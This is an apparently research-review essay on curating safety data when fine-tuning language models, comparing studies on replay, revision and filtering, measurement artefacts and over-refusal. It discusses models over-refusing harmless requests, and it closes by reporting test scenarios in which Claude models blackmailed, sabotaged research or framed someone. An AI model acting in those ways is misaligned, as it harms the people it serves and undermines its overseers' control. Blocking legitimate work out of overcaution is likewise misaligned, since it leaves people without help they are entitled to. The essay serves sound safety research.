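This helps reconcile the two studies. In the simplified case, replacing every compliant answer with a refusal changes the push from u − q to u, an improvement of q. When the model generated the data, q is its own rate of compliance, so a safe model gains almost nothing from the correction. In outside data, q is the same for every model, so a safe model can gain as much as an unsafe one. The correction also matters more for the safe model, because uncorrected data will harm it but can still help the unsafe one. The OLMo 2 results fit this account. Training on the model's own unrevised answers protected it about as well as training on revised ones, while training on Aegis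 more than doubled its harmful score.

Safer models also gained more when Zhang and colleagues applied DataRx to data generated with GR-SAP, which fits the pattern less well because this data did not come from a public dataset. Selection lowered the attack success rate from 11.99% to 3.40% in Llama 3, from 9.97% to 4.73% in Qwen2.5 and from 53.67% to 50.33% in Mistral. But this experiment includes no model as safe as OLMo 2, and it compares ways of choosing among generated examples, whereas the ablation by Fang and colleagues compares corrected examples with uncorrected ones.

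The studies differ in other ways that make their numbers hard to compare. Fang and colleagues used version 0.3 of Mistral's 7B Instruct model, and Zhang and colleagues used version 0.2. Fang and colleagues set the maximum learning rate, or training step size, to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Zhang and colleagues set it to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but they used LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate. They found that raising the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ made fine-tuning considerably more damaging in all three of their models. They also used a tenth as much safety data as Fang and colleagues, and tested with direct harmful requests, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Fang and colleagues also tested disguised and harmless prompts, and used WildGuard as the judge.

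These differences may explain why random BeaverTails examples left Mistral about as harmful as before in one study and made it more harmful in the other. The rise from 78.75% to 88.31% more likely came from the model learning to engage with harmful requests in general than from it moving towards the data's own level of harmfulness. The second explanation would require that level to be above 88%, but only about 55% of BeaverTails labels are "unsafe".

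Neither study tested curated outside data on OLMo 2, the case that matters most for a very safe model. Fang and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the Aegis answers without revising them or selecting among them, and Zhang and colleagues did not include OLMo 2. Better answers would probably remove the harm, but there is no direct evidence that they would make OLMo 2 safer than its own data does.

Training on safer answers from outside sources can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In tests on LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images and text, *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that safety data from external teacher models greatly reduced the attack success rate but increased over-refusal, and moved the model's weights and typical outputs further from the original. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data in their mathematics runs, lower attack success rates generally came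 with more refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest. For a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests, the added over-refusal could easily outweigh the benefit of removing the little harm that remains.

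## Is the difference real or a product of measurement?

OLMo 2 gave so few harmful answers that no correction could have lowered its score by much. A small gain in such a model could reflect this limit, chance or the choice of test. The contrast with Llama 3 is too large to be chance and appears on every reasonable scale, but it is much less certain that starting safety caused the contrast. The wider trend across the four models in GR-SAP appears only when the gain is measured in percentage points.

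### The same gain on three scales

Measuring in percentage points puts OLMo 2 at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison uses the fraction of the harm that disappeared or the change in log-odds. If p is the share of harmful answers, the odds are p / (1 − p) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The log-odds scale has no floor, and on it a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a fall from 10% to about 1.1%.

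The table applies all three scales to the averages that Fang and colleagues report for the full post-processing.

| | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with unprocessed data | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Score after post-processing | 0.50% | 0.58% |
| Gain in points | 0.05 | 5.33 |
| Relative reduction | 9% | 90% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.10 | 2.38 |

Llama 3 gained more on all three scales, so the choice of scale does not explain the result. If OLMo 2 had matched Llama 3's gain in log-odds, its score would have fallen to about 0.05%, which may be too low for the test to measure.

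### A floor above zero

Both models finished between 0.5% and 0.6%, which may be close to the lowest score the test can give. Suppose that a guard model wrongly flags a fraction f of safe answers and misses a fraction m of harmful ones. If the true share of harmful answers is h, then

measured score = f + h(1 − f − m)

Because of false alarms, a perfectly safe model would score f instead of zero. This could hide a large relative improvement in OLMo 2 while barely affecting the figure for Llama 3.

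If false alarms are equally common in both models, f cannot be much higher than 0.34%, the lowest score in the ablation, which Llama 3 received after training on MATH with revised data. Subtracting 0.34 points from every score gives a relative reduction of 24% for OLMo 2 and 96% for Llama 3, so the gap narrows but remains wide. The limit is approximate because the 0.34% score had a standard deviation of 0.18 and OLMo 2's answers might produce more false alarms than Llama 3's.

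The remaining harm could also be real, if both models answer the same few difficult requests. Checking whether the guard model flagged the same prompts for both models, and having people read the answers, would help settle this. OLMo 2's starting scores suggest that many of its flagged answers are open to dispute. On BeaverTails, WildGuard flagged 0.33% of OLMo 2's answers and Llama Guard 3 flagged none, while on the WildGuard test set Llama Guard 3 flagged twice as many as WildGuard. The two guard models' averages, 0.60% and 0.56%, are close partly because these differences cancel out.

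The measured rate of harmful answers can also be too low, because automated judges miss some of them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, two people labelled 200 answers without seeing the verdicts of the automated judge, GPT-4o-mini. They found 1 safe answer among the 100 the judge had called unsafe, and 13 unsafe answers among the 100 it had called safe. The sample included answers from models with no safety training, so a judge would miss less harm in OLMo 2. But if only one in 200 of the OLMo 2 answers judged safe were harmful, the model's true rate would be about double the measured one.

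Fang and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so they tested only each model's most likely answer. Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for insults aimed at Asian students and sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7. It rebuked the user in one sample and wrote a xenophobic attack in another. A failure that occurs in one sample out of twenty will rarely appear at temperature zero. Revision may therefore have removed failures in OLMo 2 that the test could not detect.

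### Why gains rise with the starting score

With more than two models, the natural check is to plot each model's gain against its score before the intervention. This is misleading because the earlier score is part of both quantities. Let x be the score before and y the score after, so that the gain is x − y. If x and y have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r, then

covariance of x and (x − y) = σ²(1 − r), and variance of (x − y) = 2σ²(1 − r)

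correlation of x and (x − y) = σ²(1 − r) / (σ × σ√(2(1 − r))) = √((1 − r) / 2)

If the two scores are unrelated, r is zero and the correlation is about 0.71, so even random numbers would make it look as if less safe models gain more. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, which concerns recovery after a stroke, therefore recommends comparing such a correlation with −0.71, the value expected from unrelated scores, rather than with zero. The sign is negative because change there means the later score minus the earlier one.

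Measurement error can also make an intervention seem to help more when a model starts out less safe. Suppose that two models both have a true harmful score of 5%, but chance gives one 6% and the other 4%. After an intervention that has no effect, both will probably score closer to 5%, so the first will seem to have improved and the second to have got worse. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs reported larger falls in patients who started with higher pressure, and some researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under more suitable analysis. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* warns against the same inference.

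Such a relationship can be real despite coupling. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* defends regressing the gain on the earlier score, on the grounds that this describes the same relationship as regressing the later score on the earlier one. If the second regression has a slope of 0.3, the first must have a slope of 0.7, so it is a mistake to treat the first slope as new evidence.

A common remedy, Oldham's method, correlates the gain with the sum or average of the two scores. This correlation is zero if the scores are equally spread out before and after the intervention. The table below shows both calculations for the four models in GR-SAP, where x is the harmful score after fine-tuning without safety data and y is the score with the full method.

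| Correlation across the four models | In points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and earlier score | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gain and average of both scores (Oldham) | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Less safe models clearly gained more when safety is measured in points, even with Oldham's correction, but the relationship disappears in log-odds. The remaining correlation of 0.25 is almost exactly what coupling alone would produce, since the log-odds before and after curation have a correlation of 0.88 and nearly the same spread.

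Tu (2016) explains in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* that switching to percentages does not remove the problem. Tu proposes comparing the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which should stay the same if the percentage change is unrelated to the starting value. Across the four models, it was 1.15 without safety data and 1.07 with GR-SAP, so there is little sign that less safe models had larger percentage reductions.

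Four models are too few for a formal test, and these figures cover replay and revision together. They are consistent with revision having a much larger effect in Llama 3 than in OLMo 2, but they weaken the case that this difference is part of a steady trend in which the proportional benefit grows as starting safety falls.

Measuring the benefit of curation requires a comparison with fine-tuning alone, because an unsafe model can become safer without any curation, as Qwen3 4B did after mathematics training. In the same experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, its harmful rate also fell from 27.01% to 14.15% after training on science questions and to 5.18% after training on yes-or-no questions. If the team had added safety data and compared only the harmful rates before and after training, these drops would have looked like an effect of that data.

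### Variation between runs

Fraser and colleagues show most clearly how much chance can affect a safety score. They did 30 fine-tuning runs and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for 150 checkpoints in total. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of harmful requests after four passes through Dolly with one random seed and 82% with another. The two models were otherwise trained in the same way, yet they differed on about 40 of the benchmark's 440 prompts. Scores also varied when the team tested a single model repeatedly, and varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. They recommend several runs for any claim that one model or method is safer than another, even if this means testing fewer models.

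Fang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, which is enough to roughly estimate the standard error of the gain from post-processing. It is about 0.04 points for OLMo 2 and 0.45 for Llama 3, under the cautious assumption that the scores for all five tasks rise and fall together, so that averaging over tasks removes none of the variation. OLMo 2's gain of 0.05 points is 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance, while Llama 3's gain of 5.33 points is about 12 standard errors.

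The more important quantity is the difference between the two gains, called the interaction. It is 2.28 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.3, so chance variation between training runs is very unlikely to explain it. This calculation does not show whether different test prompts, another judge or a fresh batch of generated safety data would give the same result.

The choice of prompts matters a great deal for OLMo 2. Its starting score of 1.45% on WildJailbreak is about 33 flagged answers. If the entire 0.05-point gain in the four-test average came from WildJailbreak, it would amount to four or five answers.

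### When the judge misreads the answer

A judge can also make errors that depend on the fine-tuning task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. The models then often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The measured harmful rate rose from 27.01% to 48.74% in Qwen3 4B and from 6.80% to 35.76% in Qwen3 8B, but much of the rise occurred because the models had lost the ability to answer in sentences.

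GR-SAP's scores show no sign of the same problem, although it could arise there because three of the five tasks (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA) also train the model to answer with one letter. Without safety data, Llama 3 averaged 5.63% after these three tasks and 7.27% after the two mathematics tasks, which require worked solutions. Qwen2.5 averaged 16.12% and 16.86%. Revision also lowered Llama 3's score after every task, including the mathematics ones.

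The choice of guard model has a larger effect, especially for Mistral. The two guard models disagreed most on BeaverTails, where WildGuard flagged 31.38% of the original Mistral's answers and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.90%. With WildGuard, Mistral's average after GR-SAP was 13.68%, nearly 24 points below its starting score. With Llama Guard 3, Mistral's starting average was only 23.60%, so an improvement of that size would be possible only if almost nothing was flagged afterwards. For the other three models, the two guard models' averages differed by about a point or less. The gain for Mistral, the least safe model, therefore depends most on the choice of guard model, and it is also the point that dominates any plot of gain against starting safety.

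### Other differences between the two models

OLMo 2 may score well partly because its safety training made it familiar with WildGuard and WildJailbreak prompts. The other two tests partly check for this.

| Test | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 1.45% | 10.50% | 7.2 |
| WildGuard test set | 0.41% | 2.49% | 6.1 |
| BeaverTails | 0.33% | 1.39% | 4.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.20% | 0.53% | 2.7 |

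OLMo 2 was safer on all four tests, so its familiarity with some of them can't explain the whole difference. But its advantage was largest on the two tests that resemble its training data, and Llama 3 also looks safe on the other two.

Without WildJailbreak, the average starting score would be 0.31% for OLMo 2, 1.47% for Llama 3, 2.68% for Qwen2.5 and 28.76% for Mistral. A study using only the other three tests might have grouped the first three models together.

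However, Llama 3 also benefited on the three tests other than WildJailbreak. After training on GSM8K without safety data, it scored 22.88% on WildJailbreak and 9.24% on average across all four tests, which implies about 4.7% on the other three. With GR-SAP, it scored 0.86% on WildJailbreak and 0.44% on average, which implies about 0.3% on the other three. These figures are for the full method, and Fang and colleagues do not break the ablation down by test, so it is unknown how much of this improvement came from revision.

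WildGuard also both selected the responses to revise and judged the finished models. A model trained on the corrections could learn to avoid whatever WildGuard flags, including harmless answers, and would score better for it. If WildGuard missed some harm when selecting responses, it would probably miss the same kind of harm when judging the models. This would favour Llama 3, which probably received more corrections than OLMo 2.

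This circularity is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.70% of the original Llama 3's answers, about 72% of WildGuard's 3.73%. If that proportion also held for the model trained on unprocessed data, Llama Guard 3 would have flagged about 4.3% of its answers. For the gain to shrink to OLMo 2's 9%, Llama Guard 3 would have to flag 3.9% of answers after revision, nearly seven times as many as WildGuard did. Scoring the saved answers with a second guard model would test this directly with little extra work.

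The models also reached their starting safety through different training. Fang and colleagues used a version of OLMo 2 that had completed supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, whereas their Llama 3 was the finished chat model. Replay is supervised fine-tuning, so it may restore refusals more easily in a model that learned them that way. If so, OLMo 2's training, rather than its starting safety, would explain why unrevised data worked so well for it.

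### Varying safety within one model

Some of these problems disappear when researchers give the same model different amounts of safety training. Hsiung and colleagues came closest to this by building versions of Llama 2 7B with different numbers of safety examples. They fine-tuned each version on Alpaca and on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, with and without added safety data. The added data made up 3% of the training examples.

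The table shows the harmful scores without and with this data. The rows for 1,000 and 5,000 examples use randomly chosen safety data. The gains are new calculations, with log-odds gains in brackets.

| Initial safety examples | Starting score | SAMSum: without, with | Gain | Alpaca: without, with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.33% | 55.67%, 17.67% | 38.00 (1.77) | 55.33%, 31.67% | 23.66 (0.98) |
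| 1,000 | 21.67% | 48.67%, 6.33% | 42.34 (2.64) | 56.33%, 30.67% | 25.66 (1.07) |
| 5,000 | 6.67% | 36.67%, 3.33% | 33.34 (2.82) | 41.33%, 23.00% | 18.33 (0.86) |
| About 7,700 | 3.33% | 29.67%, 2.67% | 27.00 (2.73) | 32.33%, 21.67% | 10.66 (0.55) |

The safest version gained least on both tasks when measured in points. In log-odds, it still gained least on Alpaca, but the version with no safety training gained least on SAMSum. The effect of starting safety therefore depends on the task and the measurement scale, even within one model.

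Hsiung and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. Their scores move in steps of a third of a percentage point, which implies about 300 test prompts, so the difference between 3.33% and 2.67% is only two answers. The experiment also tests adding safety data rather than correcting it, so it bears more on replay than on revision.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* makes a similar comparison in three model families. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5 whose built-in refusals other developers had removed, then repeated the work with the original releases. They compared ordinary DPO with a method that introduces training examples from easy to hard and periodically updates the reference model that DPO measures change against. The table shows the average harmful response rate across three benchmarks.

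| Model | Refusals removed: ordinary, new method | Reduction | Original release: ordinary, new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2%, 13.9% | 37% | 2.5%, 1.3% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.1%, 13.3% | 65% | 1.8%, 1.6% | 11% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10.3%, 2.6% | 75% | 1.9%, 1.1% | 41% |

The gain in points was necessarily much smaller in every original release, because there was little harm left to remove. The relative gain was also smaller in Qwen3 and Yi, but larger in Llama 3. The results for the original releases come from single runs, and nearly all of the remaining harm was on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench. The method also reorders the training data instead of changing its content. These results clearly show a floor effect, but they don't establish that safer models respond less to correction.

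### A more decisive test

A better experiment would combine the graded models of Hsiung and colleagues with the ablation of Fang and colleagues. Researchers would train one base model to four or more levels of safety, fine-tune every version on the same tasks, and compare corrected with uncorrected safety data. The analysis could use the model

log-odds of a harmful answer = a + bC + cS + d(C × S)

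where C is 1 for corrected data and 0 for uncorrected data, and S is the version's starting log-odds of harm, measured from the average version. The coefficient b is the effect of correction at average starting safety, and d is the interaction. If d is zero, correction lowers the log-odds equally at every level, and safe models gain fewer points only because they have less harm to remove. If d is negative, correction has a stronger effect in less safe models. Measuring S on separate prompts would prevent errors in the starting score from entering both sides of the comparison.

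Correction could have a stronger effect in unsafe models only because they have more responses to correct. To check this, the researchers would run the experiment in two ways. In the first, each version of the model would write its own safety data under the standard recipe, so the number of corrections would vary. In the second, every version would receive the same requests and the same number of corrected responses. If the benefit of correction depended on starting safety only in the first, the difference would come from the number of corrections rather than the model's sensitivity to them.

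The test prompts should come from sources that no stage of training used, and the judge should not be the guard model that selected the responses. People should read all the flagged answers from the safest versions and a sample of the rest. The random seed should vary from the initial safety training onwards, because chance at that stage affects both a model's starting score and its fragility.

The safest versions would also need far more test prompts. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed in each group is about

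n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a halving of Llama 3's 5.91% would take about 760 prompts, compared with about 8,500 for OLMo 2's 0.55%. Confirming OLMo 2's observed fall from 0.55% to 0.50% would take roughly 330,000. Using the same prompts in both groups would reduce these numbers, but OLMo 2 would still need many more prompts than Llama 3.

Harder prompts would be more practical than hundreds of thousands of easy ones. But if researchers choose prompts that a model failed on, some of those failures will have happened by chance and will disappear on a second attempt, which would look like a benefit of curation. Researchers should therefore choose the prompts using one set of models and measure the effect in another.

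The experiment would also need repeating in a second model family and in newer models. The four models in GR-SAP date from 2024, and the two graded comparisons used Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5, all released before 2026. If newer models refuse more of the standard test prompts, the floor will hide even more of any difference between them.

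## Deciding where to spend curation effort

When a model starts with a low harmful score, revising its own answers will probably help little, but the score is a poor guide to how much filtering data or checking outside data will help. A developer therefore has to decide about each kind of curation separately. However, finding out what a model needs can take more work than simply curating its data.

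### Returns vary, but computing is cheap

The argument for targeting curation is that the same effort improves safety much more in some models than in others. In the ablation by Fang and colleagues, revision prevented far more harmful answers in Llama 3 than in OLMo 2, so a developer who pays people to check each revised answer should start with Llama 3. Meta has already adjusted its data by model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company's 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to reach comparable safety, though this compares models by size, not by starting safety.

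The safety benefit of curation also depends on the fine-tuning task. When Zhang and colleagues added one randomly chosen Aegis example for every 100 task examples, attack success rates changed as follows.

| Model | Mathematics: without, with Aegis | Code: without, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 30.96%, 5.37% | 28.48%, 21.75% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.63%, 13.46% | 20.67%, 3.19% |
| Mistral | 90.27%, 27.85% | 81.92%, 80.71% |

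The same dataset removed most of Mistral's harmful answers after mathematics training but almost none after code training. The pattern was reversed for Qwen2.5. Some of this could be chance, since the team doesn't report how much results vary between runs, but a developer could not have predicted these results from the models' starting rates of harmful answers.

Automated tools also work better on some types of harm than on others. When Meta used Llama Guard 3 to screen the English answers of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the filter removed all the violations about elections but only 31% of those about suicide and self-harm. A developer who relies on a similar guard model to find unsafe answers may need people to check those about suicide and self-harm.

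The case for curating every model's data in the same way is that much of the work is cheap. Preparing a model's safety data took Fang and colleagues 13 minutes, which would cost about 65 cents at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, and a developer can reuse the data for other tasks. Scoring Tulu 3 took Reddy and colleagues an hour on eight GPUs, which would cost about $24 at the same rate, or roughly 26 cents per 10,000 examples.

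Correcting outside data can be just as cheap. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini replace about 3,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers with refusals, which cost roughly $0.70 and took around five hours. Training on the corrected examples led to a lower attack success rate than training on BeaverTails examples already labelled safe, at every sample size tested.

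Deciding carefully to skip curation is expensive compared with these figures, because it requires trial training runs, thousands of test answers and someone to read the doubtful ones. A developer who skips those checks and relies on the average could miss a weakness like Qwen2.5's on disguised requests, or fragility like Llama 3.1's.

Automated steps that need few resources, such as revising a model's own answers, are worth running on every model. Steps that take up people's time, may wrongly filter out task data, or may make the model less willing to answer harmless questions are better reserved for the models likely to benefit most.

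### The cost of too much safety data

Fang and colleagues tried safety-data mixing ratios from 0 to 0.3 and found that harm usually fell at first and then rose again as the ratio increased. Too much safety data was still much better than none. Llama 3 trained on GSM8K scored 8.07% on WildJailbreak at a ratio of 0.3, where harm had already rebounded, compared with 22.88% with no safety data.

OLMo 2 also benefited from a moderate amount of replay. At a ratio of 0.1, its WildJailbreak score fell from 2.94% to 1.67% after GSM8K and from 3.02% to 1.38% after MATH. These reductions are larger than the average over all four tests would suggest, and are another reason to keep replay even for a very safe model.

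The best proportion of safety data may differ between safety datasets. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data in GSM8K training, a small amount of Aegis greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it. They suggest that a narrow set of examples makes the model overfit to "local risk patterns". Adding more randomly chosen BeaverTails examples made the models less safe.

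Safety data can also reduce task performance. With GR-SAP, Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.35% to 73.09% on WinoGrande and from 56.93% to 52.71% on MedQA. These drops are uncertain, since the standard deviations with GR-SAP were 8.49 and 3.75 points. OLMo 2 lost less than a point on each benchmark.

Over-refusal is a more consistent drawback. Pham and colleagues found that it rose as they added safety examples, which fits the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues reported. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) describes adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Li and colleagues, who studied safety data selection with interpretable features, cite it as evidence that more than 2,000 examples increase over-refusal. Adding 2,000 makes them about 9% of the mixture, close to the ratio of 0.1 that gave Fang and colleagues their best harmful scores. Fang and colleagues did not measure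 over-refusal, so their best ratio for harm may be too high overall.

The contents of the data matter as much as the quantity. Li and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had no prior safety training and trained it on 2,400 examples, in three different mixtures. The harmless requests in these mixtures sound dangerous.

| Training examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
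|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.09% | 56.48% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 4.38% | 27.73% |
| Harmless requests only | 27.40% | 18.11% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless ones raised the unsafe rate by 2.29 percentage points and lowered over-refusal by 28.75 points. If a service receives equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it avoids about 13 wrong refusals for each additional unsafe answer. That trade might be acceptable for a homework helper but not for a system that answers questions about pathogens.

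The same reasoning limits how much over-refusal a developer should accept in return for curating a safe model's data. Suppose a developer considers one harmful answer as bad as ten wrong refusals, and again expects equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Revision lowered OLMo 2's harmful score by 0.07 points, so a rise of 0.7 points in over-refusal would cancel the benefit. Llama 3's harmful score fell by 5.41 points, which would justify a rise of up to 54 points.

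### Getting more from fewer examples

A developer can limit over-refusal by using fewer but better examples. Pham and colleagues propose a method called behaviour-aware sampling, which chooses refusals evenly across categories of harm. They based it on a comparison of four types of safety data, defined by whether the request is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. When they added 50 examples of each type separately to ordinary fine-tuning data, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most.

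The team fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus examples from a pool of 2,483. The table shows the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate on a separate benchmark, SALAD-Bench. With no safety data, the harm score was 2.37 and the attack success rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random selection | Behaviour-aware selection |
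|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16, 50.73% | 2.07, 46.94% |
| 150 | 1.48, 27.39% | 1.19, 20.39% |
| 250 | 0.95, 14.36% | 0.80, 11.87% |
| 500 | 0.64, 8.70% | 0.61, 7.79% |
| 1,000 | 0.57, 7.12% | 0.53, 6.25% |

The advantage of selected over random examples was greatest at around 150 examples and small by 500. Interpolating between the random results suggests that matching the harm score from 150 selected examples would take about 205 random ones. Selection therefore saved roughly 55 examples, which is useful if each one is expensive or adds to over-refusal, but matters little if safety data is plentiful and has no side effects.

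Pham and colleagues also compared selection in Llama 3 before and after Meta's chat and safety training. With 100 examples, selection lowered the harm score from 1.80 to 1.57 in the pretrained model and from 0.83 to 0.70 in the chat model, reductions of 13% and 16%. The harm score fell more in absolute terms in the less safe model, but the proportional reductions were similar.

Behaviour-aware sampling doesn't use the target model's answers, so a developer can use one selection for many models. It still compares fairly well with DataRx, which does use them. When Zhang and colleagues used Aegis, behaviour-aware sampling lowered the attack success rate by 1.46 points in Llama 3, 8.12 in Qwen2.5 and 4.87 in Mistral, compared with random selection. These reductions are about half to nine-tenths of the reductions from DataRx.

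Li and colleagues select examples by how many kinds of risk they cover. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's hidden states into many features. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons or copyright. To find the features related to safety, the team compares how often each one is active in safety prompts and in ordinary instructions:

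score = log[p_safety / (1 − p_safety)] − log[p_general / (1 − p_general)]

where each p is the share of prompts that activate the feature. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones scores about 3.0. Using log-odds gives rare features a high score if they are much more common in safety data. Every feature with a positive score counts as related to safety.

The method then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. A 17-word request about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th because it touches on several risks. A 212-word request about justifying violent protests ranked 18,773rd because most of it is background and the harmful part repeats one theme. Selecting 1,200 examples from one dataset this way led to an average unsafe rate of 8.9% on six tests, compared with 13.1% for random selection and 10.9% for the same method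 without the length adjustment.

The full dataset, called LIS, combines 1,200 selected safety examples with 1,200 harmless requests that sound dangerous. One model creates the harmless half by rewriting each request until a guard model flags it, while another model checks that the request is still harmless. The table compares LIS with larger datasets on two models without safety training, using the same training settings.

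| Training data | Llama 3.1: unsafe, over-refusal | Qwen3.5 9B: unsafe, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| LIS (2,400 examples) | 4.38%, 27.73% | 9.73%, 15.87% |
| TRIDENT-Edge (2,400 random examples) | 2.26%, 52.05% | 5.06%, 35.36% |
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000 examples) | 1.97%, 49.16% | 2.75%, 40.35% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000 examples) | 10.75%, 28.52% | 10.12%, 28.46% |

LIS has the best overall balance by the team's combined F1 score. On Llama 3.1, it scored 82.32, against 79.38 for WildJailbreak. But TRIDENT-Edge left both models with fewer unsafe answers, so LIS's advantage over it comes entirely from lower over-refusal. Training on LIS took 0.99 GPU-hours, compared with estimates of 11.5 for TRIDENT and 289.2 for WildJailbreak under their developers' own training procedures. Selecting the data took 10.7 milliseconds per example, or about three and a half minutes for 19,000 examples.

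Both methods choose better data for models in general, without first checking how safe a particular model is. The LIS safety tests also started from models with no safety training, so they do not show how much an already safe model would gain.

### A procedure for choosing

A developer can begin by measuring how often the original model gives harmful answers in each category of harm, using both plain and disguised requests. The developer should also run a separate test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, to detect over-refusal from the start. Each category needs enough prompts to support a conclusion, because a model that gives no harmful answers to n prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. The BeaverTails evaluation set has 700 prompts across 14 categories, or about 50 per category, so a model that gives no harmful answers in one category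 could still have a true rate of 6% there. With 300 prompts per category, the limit falls to 1%.

The next step is a small trial fine-tune on the real task data, at the learning rate planned for the final run. One version should use task data alone and another should add replay, with at least three random seeds each. The rise in harm without replay measures the model's fragility, and any rise that remains with replay is damage that filtering might prevent. A short trial can reveal serious damage because much of the harm can appear early in training. It is less reliable for ranking models, because their order can change with the amount of data.

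The developer should also check that the trial model still writes sensible answers, since a guard model can misclassify fragments as harmful. For this reason, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare the rate of harmful answers with the answers' perplexity.

The developer then needs to audit any safety data by sampling a few hundred examples, having the original model answer the same requests, and comparing its answers with those in the dataset.

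| | Model's own answer is safe | Model's own answer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset's answer is safe** | Easy example: keep some to preserve existing refusals | Hard example: keep |
| **Dataset's answer is unsafe** | Remove or revise, since it would teach the model a new failure | Revise, since it would reinforce an existing failure |

The audit should also look for refusals of harmless requests. Pham and colleagues' pool includes a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robbery, paired with a response lecturing the user that robbery is illegal. A guard model would classify this response as safe, but a model that imitates it will refuse reasonable questions.

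The results indicate which kind of curation to use:

- Replay alone is enough if the model is safe in every category and replay undoes the damage from fine-tuning. Automated revision can still run at little cost, but people need not check much of it.
- Revision deserves more effort if the model answers some requests in its safety data unsafely, especially if those failures fall in one category.
- Filtering the task data is worthwhile if replay leaves substantial damage. The developer should compare the filtered run with a run that removes the same number of random examples, and check that the model still performs the task well.

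Filtering could also target a particular harm. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the developer of a medical assistant might remove only the examples whose gradients most resemble those of harmful answers about public health. They tested their filter only on general safety, so this use is untested.

### Two models with the same average

In this invented example, a developer wants to fine-tune two models, A and B, for a health information service. Both have an average harmful score of 4%. Each cell shows the score at the start, after training on task data alone, and after training with unrevised replay.

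| Type of request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1%, 6%, 3% |
| Illegal drugs | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1%, 7%, 3% |
| Self-harm | 13%, 14%, 13% | 1%, 5%, 2% |
| Disguised requests | 1%, 2%, 1% | 13%, 30%, 28% |
| Average | 4%, 4.5%, 4% | 4%, 12%, 9% |

Model A is not very fragile, and replay undoes the little damage that occurs, so filtering the task data would gain almost nothing. About four-fifths of the model's harm comes from self-harm requests, so revision should concentrate on those. If the developer generates 512 self-harm requests, as Fang and colleagues did for each of their subjects, and the 13% rate holds, the model will answer about 67 of them unsafely. People can read all of these answers in an afternoon, along with some that the guard model passed. They should not replace every unsafe answer with a flat refusal, since someone who mentions suicide needs a supportive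 reply and information about where to get help.

With replay, Model B's average still ends 5 points above where it started, so filtering could prevent up to 5 points of harm. The model was already weak against disguised requests before this training, and filtering would not fix that. Safety data that the model generates itself may not help much either if the requests it writes are mostly undisguised. The developer could take disguised requests from an outside dataset, have the model answer them, and revise the unsafe answers.

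The audit matters for both models. Suppose 5% of the answers in each category of an outside dataset are unsafe. If training pulls a model towards the safety level of its data, as described earlier, this dataset should reduce Model A's failures on self-harm but increase its failures on fraud, where it is already safer than the data. The developer could correct the self-harm examples and then train on only those.

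### Fixing only what the test shows

Targeting can improve a model's test results without making the model much safer elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. The tests placed Claude models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

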